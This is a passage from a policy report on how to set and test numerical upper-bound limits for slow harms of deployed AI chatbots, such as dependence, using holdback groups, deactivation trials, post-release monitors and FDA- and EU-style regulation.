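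Users also affect the people around them. When someone asks a chatbot instead of a colleague, the colleague loses a conversation too. Suppose a product raises its users' risk by 50 percent and the risk of nearby non-users by 20 percent. Comparing the two groups gives a risk ratio of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, so the product appears to raise users' risk by only 25 percent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests randomising whole groups, such as teams or classes, where members influence one another. That takes more data, because classmates tend to have similar outcomes. With classes of 30 and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates' outcomes, a trial needs 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45, times as many events, about 1,500 instead of 611.

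### When both groups use AI

Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but it can't make people do as they are told. Some of the exposed group will ignore the product, and some of the comparison group will find an equivalent. Both dilute the ratio. If users and non-users would otherwise have the same risk, then

observed ratio = (1 + u₁ × (R − 1)) / (1 + u₀ × (R − 1))

Here R is the true risk ratio for using the product, u₁ is the share of the exposed group that uses it, and u₀ is the share of the comparison group that uses it or something just as harmful. If R is 1.5, u₁ is 70 percent and u₀ is 50 percent, the observed ratio is 1.35/1.25, or 1.08. If the trial's estimate equals that ratio, the upper bound with 611 events is about 1.27, so a product that raises risk by 50 percent meets the requirement that the bound be below 1.3.

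| Exposed group using the product | Comparison group using an equivalent | Observed ratio | Upper bound, 611 events | Chance of passing 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.50 | 1.76 | about 0.01% |
| 70% | 0% | 1.35 | 1.58 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 50% | 1.20 | 1.41 | 17% |
| 70% | 50% | 1.08 | 1.27 | 63% |

More data makes this worse. With 2,000 events, the product in the last row would pass about 99 percent of the time, because the trial would measure the wrong number more precisely. With the same patterns of use, even a product that tripled the risk would show a ratio of only 1.20, and no product, however harmful, could show a ratio above 1.4 (70 divided by 50).

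If the trial records which products each person used, researchers can reverse the formula. The observed 1.08 becomes 1.5 again, but the interval widens, and its upper bound rises from 1.27 to about 5. The product now fails, as it should with so little evidence. The correction requires knowing how many people in the comparison group used rival products, which the company whose product is being tested can't learn from its own logs.

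### Paying people to stop

If there are too few non-users, researchers can start with users and pay a random selection of them to stop. Allcott and colleagues did this with Meta before the 2020 US presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week. Since everyone was asked to give up the platform for at least a week, both groups knew they were in a study about quitting. This reduced the risk that one group would drop out more than the other, or report what it thought the researchers wanted to hear.

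At the end of the experiment, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the previous four weeks. A combined score improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. That is roughly equivalent to 4 percent of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Instagram result was no longer significant after correcting for the many other outcomes measured.

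An upper-bound rule can use a result like this directly. The interval for Facebook runs from about 0.03 to 0.09 standard deviations, so the platform would have set off an alarm but stayed within a limit of 0.1. Seven earlier, much smaller experiments had intervals that averaged 0.28 standard deviations in width, which is too wide for a limit that tight. One experiment can also cover several possible harms. The same participants answered questions about politics, and *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports little or no effect on their political views.

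Most people who were paid to stay off the platform did so. During the five weeks when only one group was still being paid, 15 to 20 percent of that group used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90 percent of the others. By the dilution formula, this gap would reduce a true ratio of 1.5 to about 1.33. The published effects are already corrected for people who went back.

A bigger difficulty is that people spent most of the time they saved on other apps. In the subset whose phones the researchers could monitor, leaving Facebook cut use of its app by 37 minutes a day, but total app use fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent all of the 20 minutes they saved on other apps. So the experiment compared Facebook with whatever people used in its place. If those other apps were equally bad for mood, the experiment could have found no effect even if social media as a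 whole did a lot of damage.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with this in their AI experiment by blocking 36 assistant websites. Of the people who finished the two-week block, 81 percent complied fully, as far as the researchers could tell. Their software checked each person's ChatGPT history across all devices, but the researchers relied on people to report using other assistants on a phone.

Deactivation experiments have other limits that matter for slow harms. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited completed the study (17,802 people). People who feel unable to do without a product have the most reason to refuse the money, and they are the people a limit on dependence should protect. These experiments also measure how people recover after they stop, and recovery may be slower than the harm. A doctor who has lost skill over two years of using AI may not regain it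 in two weeks, so a two-week experiment could understate the loss.

This design is impractical for studying rare harms. If a harm affects 1 percent of people a year, it takes about 640,000 participants to produce 611 events in five weeks. At the Facebook study's rate of participation, researchers would have to invite nearly 380 million people to recruit that many. The design is much better suited to measuring average mood or loneliness than hospital admissions.

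### Holding back a feature

A company can create a comparison group without recruiting anyone by never giving some users the feature. Since 2013, Facebook has shown no newsfeed advertisements to a random 0.5 percent of its users. It assigns users to this holdback group based on a number each account receives on joining, and the assignment lasts as long as the account does. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone hates ads on social media. Or do they?* puts the group at roughly 14.5 million people.

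*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53,083 Facebook users, some of whom saw no advertisements. It asked whether each would give up Facebook for a month for a randomly chosen sum, which some of them actually received. The median price was $31.95 without advertisements and $31.04 with them, and the study had a good chance of detecting a gap of about $3. The difference was not significant, either overall or among the longest-standing members. The experiment shows that a company can keep a random comparison group intact for nine years.

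A group of this size could also detect rare harms. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, and its maker withholds from 0.5 percent of them, or 4 million people, a memory feature that lets the chatbot recall earlier conversations. If a harm affects one person in a thousand each year, the holdback group would have about 4,000 cases after a year, and the upper bound for a harmless feature would be around 1.03. Finding and confirming those cases would be much harder than getting a large enough group.

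Holdback groups work best for individual features. If a company withheld the entire chatbot, many people would use a competitor's, and the ratio would shrink again. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their result describes one user losing advertisements while everyone else keeps them. If all advertisements disappeared, prices and the site's content would change too.

Companies rarely wait this long. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed two experiments on the search function of WeChat, a Chinese social network, each with more than a million users. The experiments lasted 7 and 20 weeks. Because long experiments are so expensive, the search team ran no others on a single change in that period. In the 7-week experiment, the effect grew for two weeks before levelling off, so the early average was a poor predictor of the effect in later weeks.

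### Staggered release, encouragement and older versions

A company could also release a product to some places before others. Facebook did this in 2004 and 2005, when it opened to American colleges one after another. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who used this rollout to estimate that access lowered students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Whole campuses gained access together, so the figure includes effects that students had on each other, which experiments on scattered individuals largely miss. (Facebook had no newsfeed then, so the estimate may not apply to the later product.)

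Researchers can compare users with non-users only until the last group gets access. If the last school gets an AI tutor six months after the first, researchers can never compare two-year users with non-users. They can still compare 24 months of use with 18, but that difference may be small.

A gentler method is encouragement, in which researchers randomly choose who gets an offer of access, a reminder or a payment, then compare people by what they were offered, whether or not they took it up. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which randomly chosen pupils in English secondary schools got four weeks of access to Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, while the other pupils revised however they liked. Of 929 pupils, 644 took the final test, and those with Medly scored about a third of a standard deviation higher. Within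 the Medly group, pupils who answered more questions also did better, but Harrison and colleagues don't treat that as an effect of the tutor, since keen pupils answer more questions.

At least some of the comparison pupils used other digital tools, including Sparx Science and BBC Bitesize. This is the right comparison for a school deciding whether to buy Medly, because those pupils would use the other tools anyway. But it would be misleading for a safety limit, because if every digital tutor weakened pupils' ability to work alone, a trial like this could still find that Medly did no harm.

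Comparing two versions of the same product, as Kirk and colleagues did with their warm and cold chatbots, largely avoids the need to find non-users. But it estimates only the difference between the versions, so if both are equally harmful the ratio is 1.00. A company that tests each release only against the previous one can also miss a gradual rise in harm. If five releases in a row each raised risk by 10 percent, users would end up with 1.61 times the original risk, although no single comparison would look alarming. Keeping one old version as a fixed reference would reveal the increase, but it would leave some users with an outdated product.

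### Linking use to health and school records

People drop out of surveys, and those who do may be the ones the product harmed. Hospital, pharmacy and school records cover nearly everyone who uses those services over many years. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Long-term Measurements* (2026) that companies privately hold most of the long-run data on AI use. Linking that data to hospital or school records would let researchers see whether heavy chatbot users later had more admissions or worse exam results. Harrison and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they linked pupils' use of Medly to their disadvantage status without exposing their identities.

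Linked records still compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, so other differences between those groups could still skew the results. The records are most useful alongside random assignment. A company could supply the list of users in a holdback group, and a health service could count diagnoses in both groups without a questionnaire. Diagnoses would still be an imperfect measure of illness, because a chatbot that urges unwell people to see a doctor would raise the number of diagnoses while doing them good.

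### A product that changes during the study

A diabetes drug stays the same molecule throughout a trial, but an AI model can be changed or retired during a study. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, dated May, August and November, and warns that a new version may not behave like the one before. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites OpenAI's January 2026 notice that it was retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A two-year study that began with the May 2024 version would still have been running when OpenAI gave that notice.

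*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping participants on a fixed version. This gives a clean answer, but after two years the answer may concern a model that nobody can use any more. The alternative is to test something that outlasts a single model:

| What the study tests | Example | What applying the result to a new model assumes |
|---|---|---|
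| A feature | Warm against neutral replies | The feature has the same effect on the new model |
| A product line | Whatever model a company's chatbot runs on at the time | The new model is about as harmful as the average of the old ones |
| A class | All AI assistants, blocked together | The harm comes from something the products share |

Testing a feature gives developers the clearest guidance, since they can change or remove it. But the feature's effect may depend on the rest of the model. For example, warmth might be harmful only in a chatbot with memory of past conversations.

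Testing a product line matches what users experience, a series of models under one name, but it averages risk across versions. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on risk for 18 months of a two-year trial, but one version raises it by 80 percent for the other six months. The average risk ratio is about 1.2, and a trial with 611 events would have a 17 percent chance of passing the product line under a 1.3 limit. Harrison and colleagues suggest repeating short randomised trials as a product changes and pooling the results. They call an AI tutor a "moving intervention", whose underlying model changes quickly while functions such as feedback, and the teaching purpose behind them, change more slowly. Repeated short trials would help identify a harmful version, but only if the harm appears within weeks.

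A test of the whole class, like Zhao and colleagues' experiment, avoids the problem of substitutes and is probably the most informative for public policy. But a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether one company's product should pass.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing trial data from an old model to evaluate its replacement wherever both give the same output for the same patient. If the two models agree on 90 percent of patients, most of the old data can be reused. This assumes that doctors respond to both models in the same way and that both trials measure the same outcomes. The method suits software that gives one recommendation per patient, but not a companion chatbot, which affects someone through thousands of replies that would differ between any two models.

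### Falling rates and rising totals

Without a comparison group, researchers can still study whether a harm is becoming more common. Raw incident counts are a poor measure of this because they also rise with the number of users and with press attention. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates harm separately from exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur.

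Mengesha and colleagues' main example is Americans who seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count each such conversation as an exposure, and as harmful if the chatbot encourages the thoughts or fails to discourage them. They estimate that weekly chatbot users in the United States grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. To estimate how many users have such conversations, they apply OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent per week to all chatbots. From OpenAI's published tests, they infer that about 60 percent of these conversations counted as harmful until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that.

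| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The rate of harm nearly halved, but use tripled, so the total rose by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues label this combination "Mitigating" because exposure is growing while each exposure becomes less harmful. They stress that harm can still be large and growing under this label, and they are only moderately confident that it applies. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, their model gives a weight of 59 percent to "Mitigating", 32 percent to "Unclassifiable", and 10 percent to "Escalating", in which exposure and the rate of harm both rise.

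Monthly estimates from the same inputs suggest that the number of harmful conversations was falling quickly by the end of 2025, although the annual total rose. The estimate is about 130,000 for both January 2024 and December 2025, with seven times as many users in the later month. If use grew steadily through 2025, the estimate for July, just before the better models arrived, is around 600,000.

Mengesha and colleagues' method can't establish whether chatbots cause suicidal thoughts, because it compares one year of chatbot use with another and assumes that 0.15 percent of users seek help with such thoughts every week. If chatbots were making more people suicidal, those people should be counted as harmed. The method would instead add them to exposure, and if the chatbot answered them well, the measured rate of harm would fall.

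An upper-bound rule also works with rates, so total cases should be reported alongside its result. If a product has a steady risk ratio of 1.1 and its users triple, it causes three times as many extra cases, but its result under the rule stays the same. The choice of rate matters too, because a slow harm builds up in a person over many conversations. Suppose someone has 10 conversations a week, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to harm. A safer model cuts that chance by 45 percent, but the person likes it better and has 30 conversations a week, so their weekly risk rises by 65 percent.

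## What would an upper-bound rule for a deployed AI system look like?

An upper-bound rule for an AI product would specify, before release, which harm counts, who checks each case, how large an increase in that harm is tolerable, when researchers look at the data, and what the company must do in response to each result. No company or regulator appears to have published such a rule for slow harm to users, so the worked example below, including its numbers, was invented for this report.

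### A chatbot that writes first

A company runs a companion chatbot and wants to add daily check-ins. Each morning the chatbot would message the user first and pick up the previous day's conversation. The company worries that some users will become dependent on the chatbot.

The trial picks users at random for a holdback group, who get the chatbot without check-ins. It can therefore show whether check-ins add harm, but not whether the chatbot itself is harmful. The holdback group should contain only people who have never had check-ins, because taking them away from people used to them could cause distress in that group and make the feature look safer than it is. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) cites research in which users of AI companions reported significant distress when the AI's behaviour changed.

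A case is a user who scores above a fixed threshold on a dependence questionnaire six months after joining the trial. The example assumes that long studies have already validated this measure as an early indicator of later harms, such as losing a job or drifting away from friends. Suppose 4 percent of users without check-ins score above the threshold.

An outside research group sends the questionnaire to everyone in both groups, including people who have deleted the app. The questionnaire also asks which other chatbots they use, because holdback users who get similar messages from a competitor would pull the ratio toward 1. Clinicians then interview everyone who scores above the threshold, without knowing who had check-ins. Some people will mention the morning messages, so the clinicians who make the final decision should work from transcripts with those passages removed.

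How well clinicians agree depends on what they have to judge. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, report 97 percent agreement on whether conversations with a mental-health chatbot contained signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The reviewers in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) had the harder task of reading 185 brief accounts of harm, written after the event, and judging whether the person in each had been deluded. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Judging dependence is probably closer to the second task, which is a reason to pay for interviews with fixed questions.

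### From extra cases to a margin

The margin should start from a number of extra cases that people are prepared to accept:

margin = 1 + tolerable extra cases / cases expected without the feature

If 1.2 extra cases per 100 users are tolerable and 4 would occur anyway, the margin is 1 + 1.2/4, or 1.3, the same as the FDA's final limit for diabetes drugs. The absolute harm is also similar. Patients in SAVOR-TIMI, the saxagliptin trial, had major cardiovascular events at about 3.5 percent a year, so a ratio of 1.3 would have meant about 1 extra event per 100 patients each year. A high dependence score is much less serious than a heart attack, but a morning message also does people less good than a diabetes drug, so 1.2 may not be strict enough.

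Copying the 1.3 without checking the base rate would be a mistake. If the tolerable number stays at 1.2 per 100, the margin and the size of the study change a good deal:

| Cases per 100 users without the feature | Margin | Events needed | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 68 | 6,800 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 190 | 9,500 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 611 | 15,300 |
| 8 | 1.15 | 2,150 | 26,900 |

(The event formula gives these figures for two equal groups and 90 percent power. It slightly overstates the numbers when cases are common.)

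The same problem arises within a single product. Suppose that 20 percent of very isolated users score above the threshold without check-ins. A ratio of 1.3 would then mean 6 extra cases per 100 of these users. Limiting the increase to 1.2 extra cases per 100 would require a margin of 1.06, and the company would need roughly 50,000 isolated users to show that the ratio is below that margin. It probably can't recruit that many, so it might leave check-ins off by default for this group.

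### Two stages and one unlucky feature

The example uses the FDA's two limits. During a limited release, the company must show an upper bound below 1.8, which takes 122 events, or about 3,050 users at a rate of 4 percent. After full release, it must show an upper bound below 1.3, which takes about 15,300 users. Each stage has one planned analysis, when everyone in the sample has reached six months. Between these analyses, an independent committee reviews serious events such as hospital admissions every month, using a confidence sequence to limit false alarms. Only the committee sees those results, because a leaked early result ruined the naltrexone-bupropion trial.

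The company commits in advance to an action for every result. An alarm here means that the lower bound is above 1.

| Result | After the limited release (limit 1.8) | After the full release (limit 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Below the limit, no alarm | Release to everyone outside the holdback group | Keep the feature |
| Not below the limit, no alarm | Stay in limited release and recruit more users | Give the feature to no new users until there is enough data |
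| Below the limit, alarm | Release with a warning and an easy way to turn check-ins off | Keep the warning and try to reduce the harm |
| Not below the limit, alarm | Switch the feature off and redesign it | Give it to no new users, and phase it out for the rest |

If the company has no second result within a year of full release, it must stop offering check-ins to new users. The developer of naltrexone-bupropion never faced such a penalty.

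In this invented example, the company recruits 2,000 users for each group, and 1,525 in each group answer at six months, a dropout rate like the one in Zhao and colleagues' two-week AI block. Clinicians confirm 64 cases among users with check-ins and 58 in the holdback group. The ratio is 1.10, with an interval of 0.78 to 1.56, so the feature passes.

But 475 people in each group didn't answer. Suppose the missing users with check-ins had cases at twice the rate of those who answered, while the missing holdback users had cases at the same rate as the rest of their group. The counts would then be 104 and 76, the ratio 1.37 and the upper bound 1.83, so the feature would fail. The company should say in advance how it will treat missing answers, and spend money on finding these people. Suppose it finds most of them, and the feature still passes.

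After full release, 7,650 users in each group answer. There are 367 cases with check-ins and 306 without, a ratio of 1.20 with an interval of 1.03 to 1.39. The feature fails the limit and sets off an alarm. The data are compatible with nearly 1.6 extra cases per 100 users, above the tolerable 1.2, though the company could object that the best estimate is only 0.8. Even that estimate would mean 40,000 extra people above the threshold if 5 million people have check-ins by then.

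This result wouldn't be unusual, since a feature with a true ratio of 1.2 has a 61 percent chance of passing the first stage.

Even a pass at 1.3 would be provisional, because the uncertain link between the score and later harm widens the bound. The outside researchers therefore keep following both groups for two years and count the harm itself. If 1 percent of users suffer it by then, 15,300 people yield about 153 events, which is enough to test a limit of 1.8. Testing a limit of 1.3 would require about 61,000 people.

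### Rare harms

Some harms are far less common than a high dependence score. Suppose one person in 10,000 is admitted to hospital with a first episode of psychosis each year, and a regulator wants to rule out a 30 percent increase among users of some feature. Observing the required 611 events would take about 6.1 million person-years, such as 3 million people with the feature and 3 million without it, all followed for a year. A service with a million users would need about six years, with half its users in the holdback group throughout.

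ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so OpenAI could manage this easily, and it wouldn't need an even split. If it held a feature back from 0.5 percent of users, or 4 million people, nearly all the statistical uncertainty would come from that small group. About 153 events in that group would be enough. They would occur in roughly five months, though a slow harm would take longer to appear.

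OpenAI would still be unable to count the events, because a company can see what people type but usually not whether they went to hospital, or why. It may not know who is behind an account, and people who fall ill may stop logging in. Conversations that look psychotic are a poor substitute, because the harm is so rare that even a small rate of false flags would produce more false cases than real ones. A health service would have to match both groups to its admissions records.

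Public reports of harm can't provide a risk ratio or an upper bound because they have no comparison group, but they would be an inexpensive way to learn which harms deserve a trial. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in Britain report side effects of medicines, to cover mental-health harm from AI. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* calls for studies that follow people forward in time and connect harms to model updates.

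### Watching ten harms at once

A company or regulator will want to watch more than dependence. Sleep, loneliness, time with friends and thoughts of self-harm are plausible candidates. If there are ten unrelated indicators and each test has 90 percent power, a harmless product will pass all ten only 35 percent of the time (0.9^10).

Some technology companies already use upper-bound rules for business measures. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule that Spotify applies to changes in its music app. A team chooses "guardrail" metrics and sets a margin for each. For example, a team that wants people to play more music may have to show that podcast listening hasn't fallen by more than its margin. Spotify releases the change only if at least one target metric improves, every guardrail stays within its margin,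 no metric gets significantly worse, and checks on the experiment itself find no problems. The guardrail condition puts the burden of proof on the team, and the check for significant worsening serves as an alarm.

With ten independent guardrails and the usual 80 percent power for each, a harmless change would pass them all less than 11 percent of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues solve this by dividing the permitted chance of wrongly blocking a change by the number of tests, so that each test has more power. The individual margins and confidence levels don't need to be stricter, because each extra guardrail makes it harder for a harmful change to pass them all.

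A 90 percent chance of passing the tests for all ten harms requires about 99 percent power on each. That takes about 1,060 events per indicator for a 1.3 limit, compared with 611 for a single test. If every indicator had a base rate of 4 percent, the study would need 26,500 users instead of 15,300, which is feasible. But the rarest indicator determines how many users the study needs. If one of the ten affects only one user in 1,000 during the study, the same calculation gives about a million users.

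Combining all ten into one score would avoid the problem, but an improvement in sleep could then hide an increase in self-harm. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* warns about this kind of masking.

Requiring proof only for the main harm and setting alarms on the other nine needs fewer users, and seems the best use of a limited number of them. If the nine alarms together have a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm, each needs a multiplier of about 2.77 instead of 1.96. With 611 events, each alarm would still detect a 50 percent increase almost every time, and a 30 percent increase about two times in three.

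### What existing monitors track

Researchers have built several statistical monitors for deployed AI systems, most of which track a model's errors. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes tests for whether a change in the incoming data has made a model significantly less accurate or made its stated probabilities less reliable. An operator can run the tests continuously without raising the false-alarm rate, but needs the right answers for at least some of the model's predictions, though these can arrive late.

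*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with tests of this kind. It cites a review that found only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release. Under its proposal, a hospital first tests whether its patients or their data have changed, then whether the model's performance has dropped by more than a threshold chosen for its clinical importance. The paper leaves out language models, on the grounds that monitoring is still unsolved even for simpler systems that predict a diagnosis or a risk.

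The threshold resembles the FDA's margin, but Dolin and colleagues' test raises an alarm when the data show that the threshold has been crossed, rather than requiring proof that it hasn't. A hospital with very little data would therefore get no alarm, however bad the model had become.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make the same choice explicit. Their monitor raises an alarm when

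lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the original error rate + tolerance

The monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment, and its bounds remain valid however often the operator checks them. Because correct answers are expensive to obtain, the monitor uses a second model to predict them for most cases and a small number of true answers to correct for that model's mistakes. In one experiment, the researchers gave a question-answering model harder questions partway through. Its error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with about 530 for a monitor that used only the true answers. By default, the experiments allowed up to a 25 percent chance of a false alarm.

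Turning this into an upper-bound rule would take only simple math. The operator would require the upper bound on the current error rate to be below the lower bound on the original rate plus the tolerance. Tracking harm to users is harder, because the "right answer" would be whether a person became dependent or ill, and the model's original error rate can't serve as the baseline for that. The baseline has to come from people without the feature, followed over the same months.

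The method for reducing the number of true answers needed could still be useful. In the check-in example, software could score every user's conversations for signs of dependence, while clinicians interviewed a random sample to correct the software's errors. If the scores correlated at 0.7 with the clinicians' verdicts and covered far more people than the clinicians could interview, about half as many interviews would give the same precision (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). With a correlation of 0.3, the number of interviews would fall by only 9 percent. The researchers would have to correct the scores separately in each group, because check-ins might change how people write to the chatbot without making them more dependent.

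A monitored system can also change the outcomes used to judge it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024), a paper by university and FDA researchers, discusses an algorithm that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments for the patients it flags, fewer of them return, and the algorithm's correct warnings look like mistakes. A chatbot company that offered help to every user flagged as dependent would have the same problem checking whether its flags predict harm. Feng and colleagues consider randomly assigning patients to follow-up or ordinary discharge, which removes this bias. A chatbot company would find it much harder to defend withholding help from a random half of the users who seem to be in trouble.

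Other monitors work on a shorter timescale or don't specify the main numbers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks a safety signal while a language model generates its output, and raises an alarm as soon as the signal drops below a fixed threshold. This could stop a dangerous reply, but not a harm that builds up over months of acceptable ones. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a "risk budget", a maximum expected harm that a deployed system must stay within. This resembles a margin, but whoever adopts the framework has to define the harm and set the budget.

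### The nearest published numbers

The closest thing to a real upper bound on a deployed chatbot comes from a study of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Stamatis and colleagues, several of whom work at the company, had clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000. Six involved suicide risk or self-harm, and in all six Ash had pointed the user to crisis services. When a sample of n conversations contains no failures, the upper 95 percent bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the researchers report that Ash missed such risk in at most 0.50 percent of all conversations.

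But that is 0.50 percent of all conversations, and only about 1 percent involved any risk. Six successes out of six are consistent with a failure rate as high as 46 percent among risky conversations. Lowering that bound to 5 percent would take about 60 risky conversations without a failure, which would require a random sample of roughly 6,000 conversations. The larger audit is more reassuring. Software screened all 20,000 conversations, and clinicians reviewed the flagged ones that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found three cases of self-harm in which the user got no crisis information. But the audit measured what the chatbot did, not what happened to users afterwards, and the paper doesn't compare the result with a limit set in advance.

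The most developed numerical limits concern misuse. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate how much extra cyberattack damage a model would cause each year by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. They compare the total with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. By their central estimate, the developer of a highly capable model would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release allows. They stress that the inputs are illustrative, and they judge the evidence on biological weapons too limited to set any number.

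Their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards is also an alarm. It goes off when the lower bound on a model's success rate in a simulated network attack is above zero, which happens as soon as the model succeeds once. A model that fails all ten trials doesn't trigger it, although its true success rate could be as high as 31 percent. Under an upper-bound rule, the developer would have to run more trials before treating that model as safe.

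AI companies' own safety frameworks are mostly vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one for stating its risk tolerances without probabilities. That framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition fits a catastrophe much better than a slow rise in dependence.

The FDA has not set a numerical limit either. None of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices it had authorised by November 2025 was for mental health, according to FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), so there was no approved product to copy a limit from. At that meeting, the agency's advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that they named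 unhealthy attachment to the chatbot as a risk and wanted independent investigators to run trials of substantial length. They suggested that the maker could track patients' engagement, adherence and symptoms over time after release, but didn't say how much worse any of these could get before the maker would have to act. In August 2026, FDA (2026) requested public comments on how to monitor medical devices with generative AI once they are in use.

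## Who could require such a rule for AI, and who would act on it?

At the end of 2026, no law appears to require an AI company to show that slow harm to its users stays below a numerical limit. The European Union can inspect a chatbot company and order its product off the market, but it has not defined how much harm is too much. American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots, mostly by requiring warnings and crisis referrals.

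### What stood behind the FDA's numbers

The 2008 guidance was only a recommendation. Companies followed it because they couldn't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, and a company that ignored the 1.8 limit risked rejection after years of work. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls this control of market entry the agency's "big stick" and finds that the FDA is much weaker once a product is on sale.

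The FDA relied on the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 for the second stage, the 1.3 limit. This law lets it require a trial after approval to investigate a serious risk, but only if side-effect reports, health records and observational studies would not settle the question. A company that misses a deadline in the required timetable without good cause can no longer legally ship the drug, and the FDA can fine it up to $10 million in a single proceeding (before adjustment for inflation).

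That fine is small next to the sales of a successful drug, and banning sales over a late trial is drastic when patients depend on the medicine. This helps explain why naltrexone-bupropion stayed on the market for years without its replacement trial. In 2022, Congress addressed a similar problem with drugs that the FDA approves sooner based on an early indicator. The agency can now require the follow-up trial to be under way before it approves such a drug. A two-stage rule for AI could include a similar provision.

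The FDA also relied on people outside the company. Blinded reviewers confirmed events, and a data monitoring committee saw each group's results during the trial and could recommend stopping it. The company paid for both, but it then had to give its data to the FDA, whose statisticians could check the analysis.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, they must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and AI safety components in some regulated products, but usually not ordinary companion chatbots.

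Most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because technical standards were late. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, which may not take long for many AI products. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

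The delay doesn't explicitly include the monitoring duty, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as in force since August 2026 for some regulated products. This probably makes little practical difference for now, because the delayed parts include the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements that companies are supposed to check their systems against.

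Two other European rules are more relevant to a companion chatbot. The AI Act already bans manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services seriously damage people's physical or mental well-being. The 2026 regulation makes those assessments the starting point for judging AI built into such platforms. The assessment requirement is probably the nearest thing in EU law to a duty to measure slow harm, but it includes no comparison group or numerical limit.

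The EU's enforcement powers are much stronger than its measurement rules. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most AI systems made by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, including the leading chatbots. It can inspect a company's premises, order it to preserve data, appoint outside experts, and withdraw or recall a system. To force compliance, it can charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, that is up to about $6.8 million a day, so the total could pass the FDA's $10 million ceiling on the second day. But the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce existing obligations, none of which sets a limit on dependence or loneliness.

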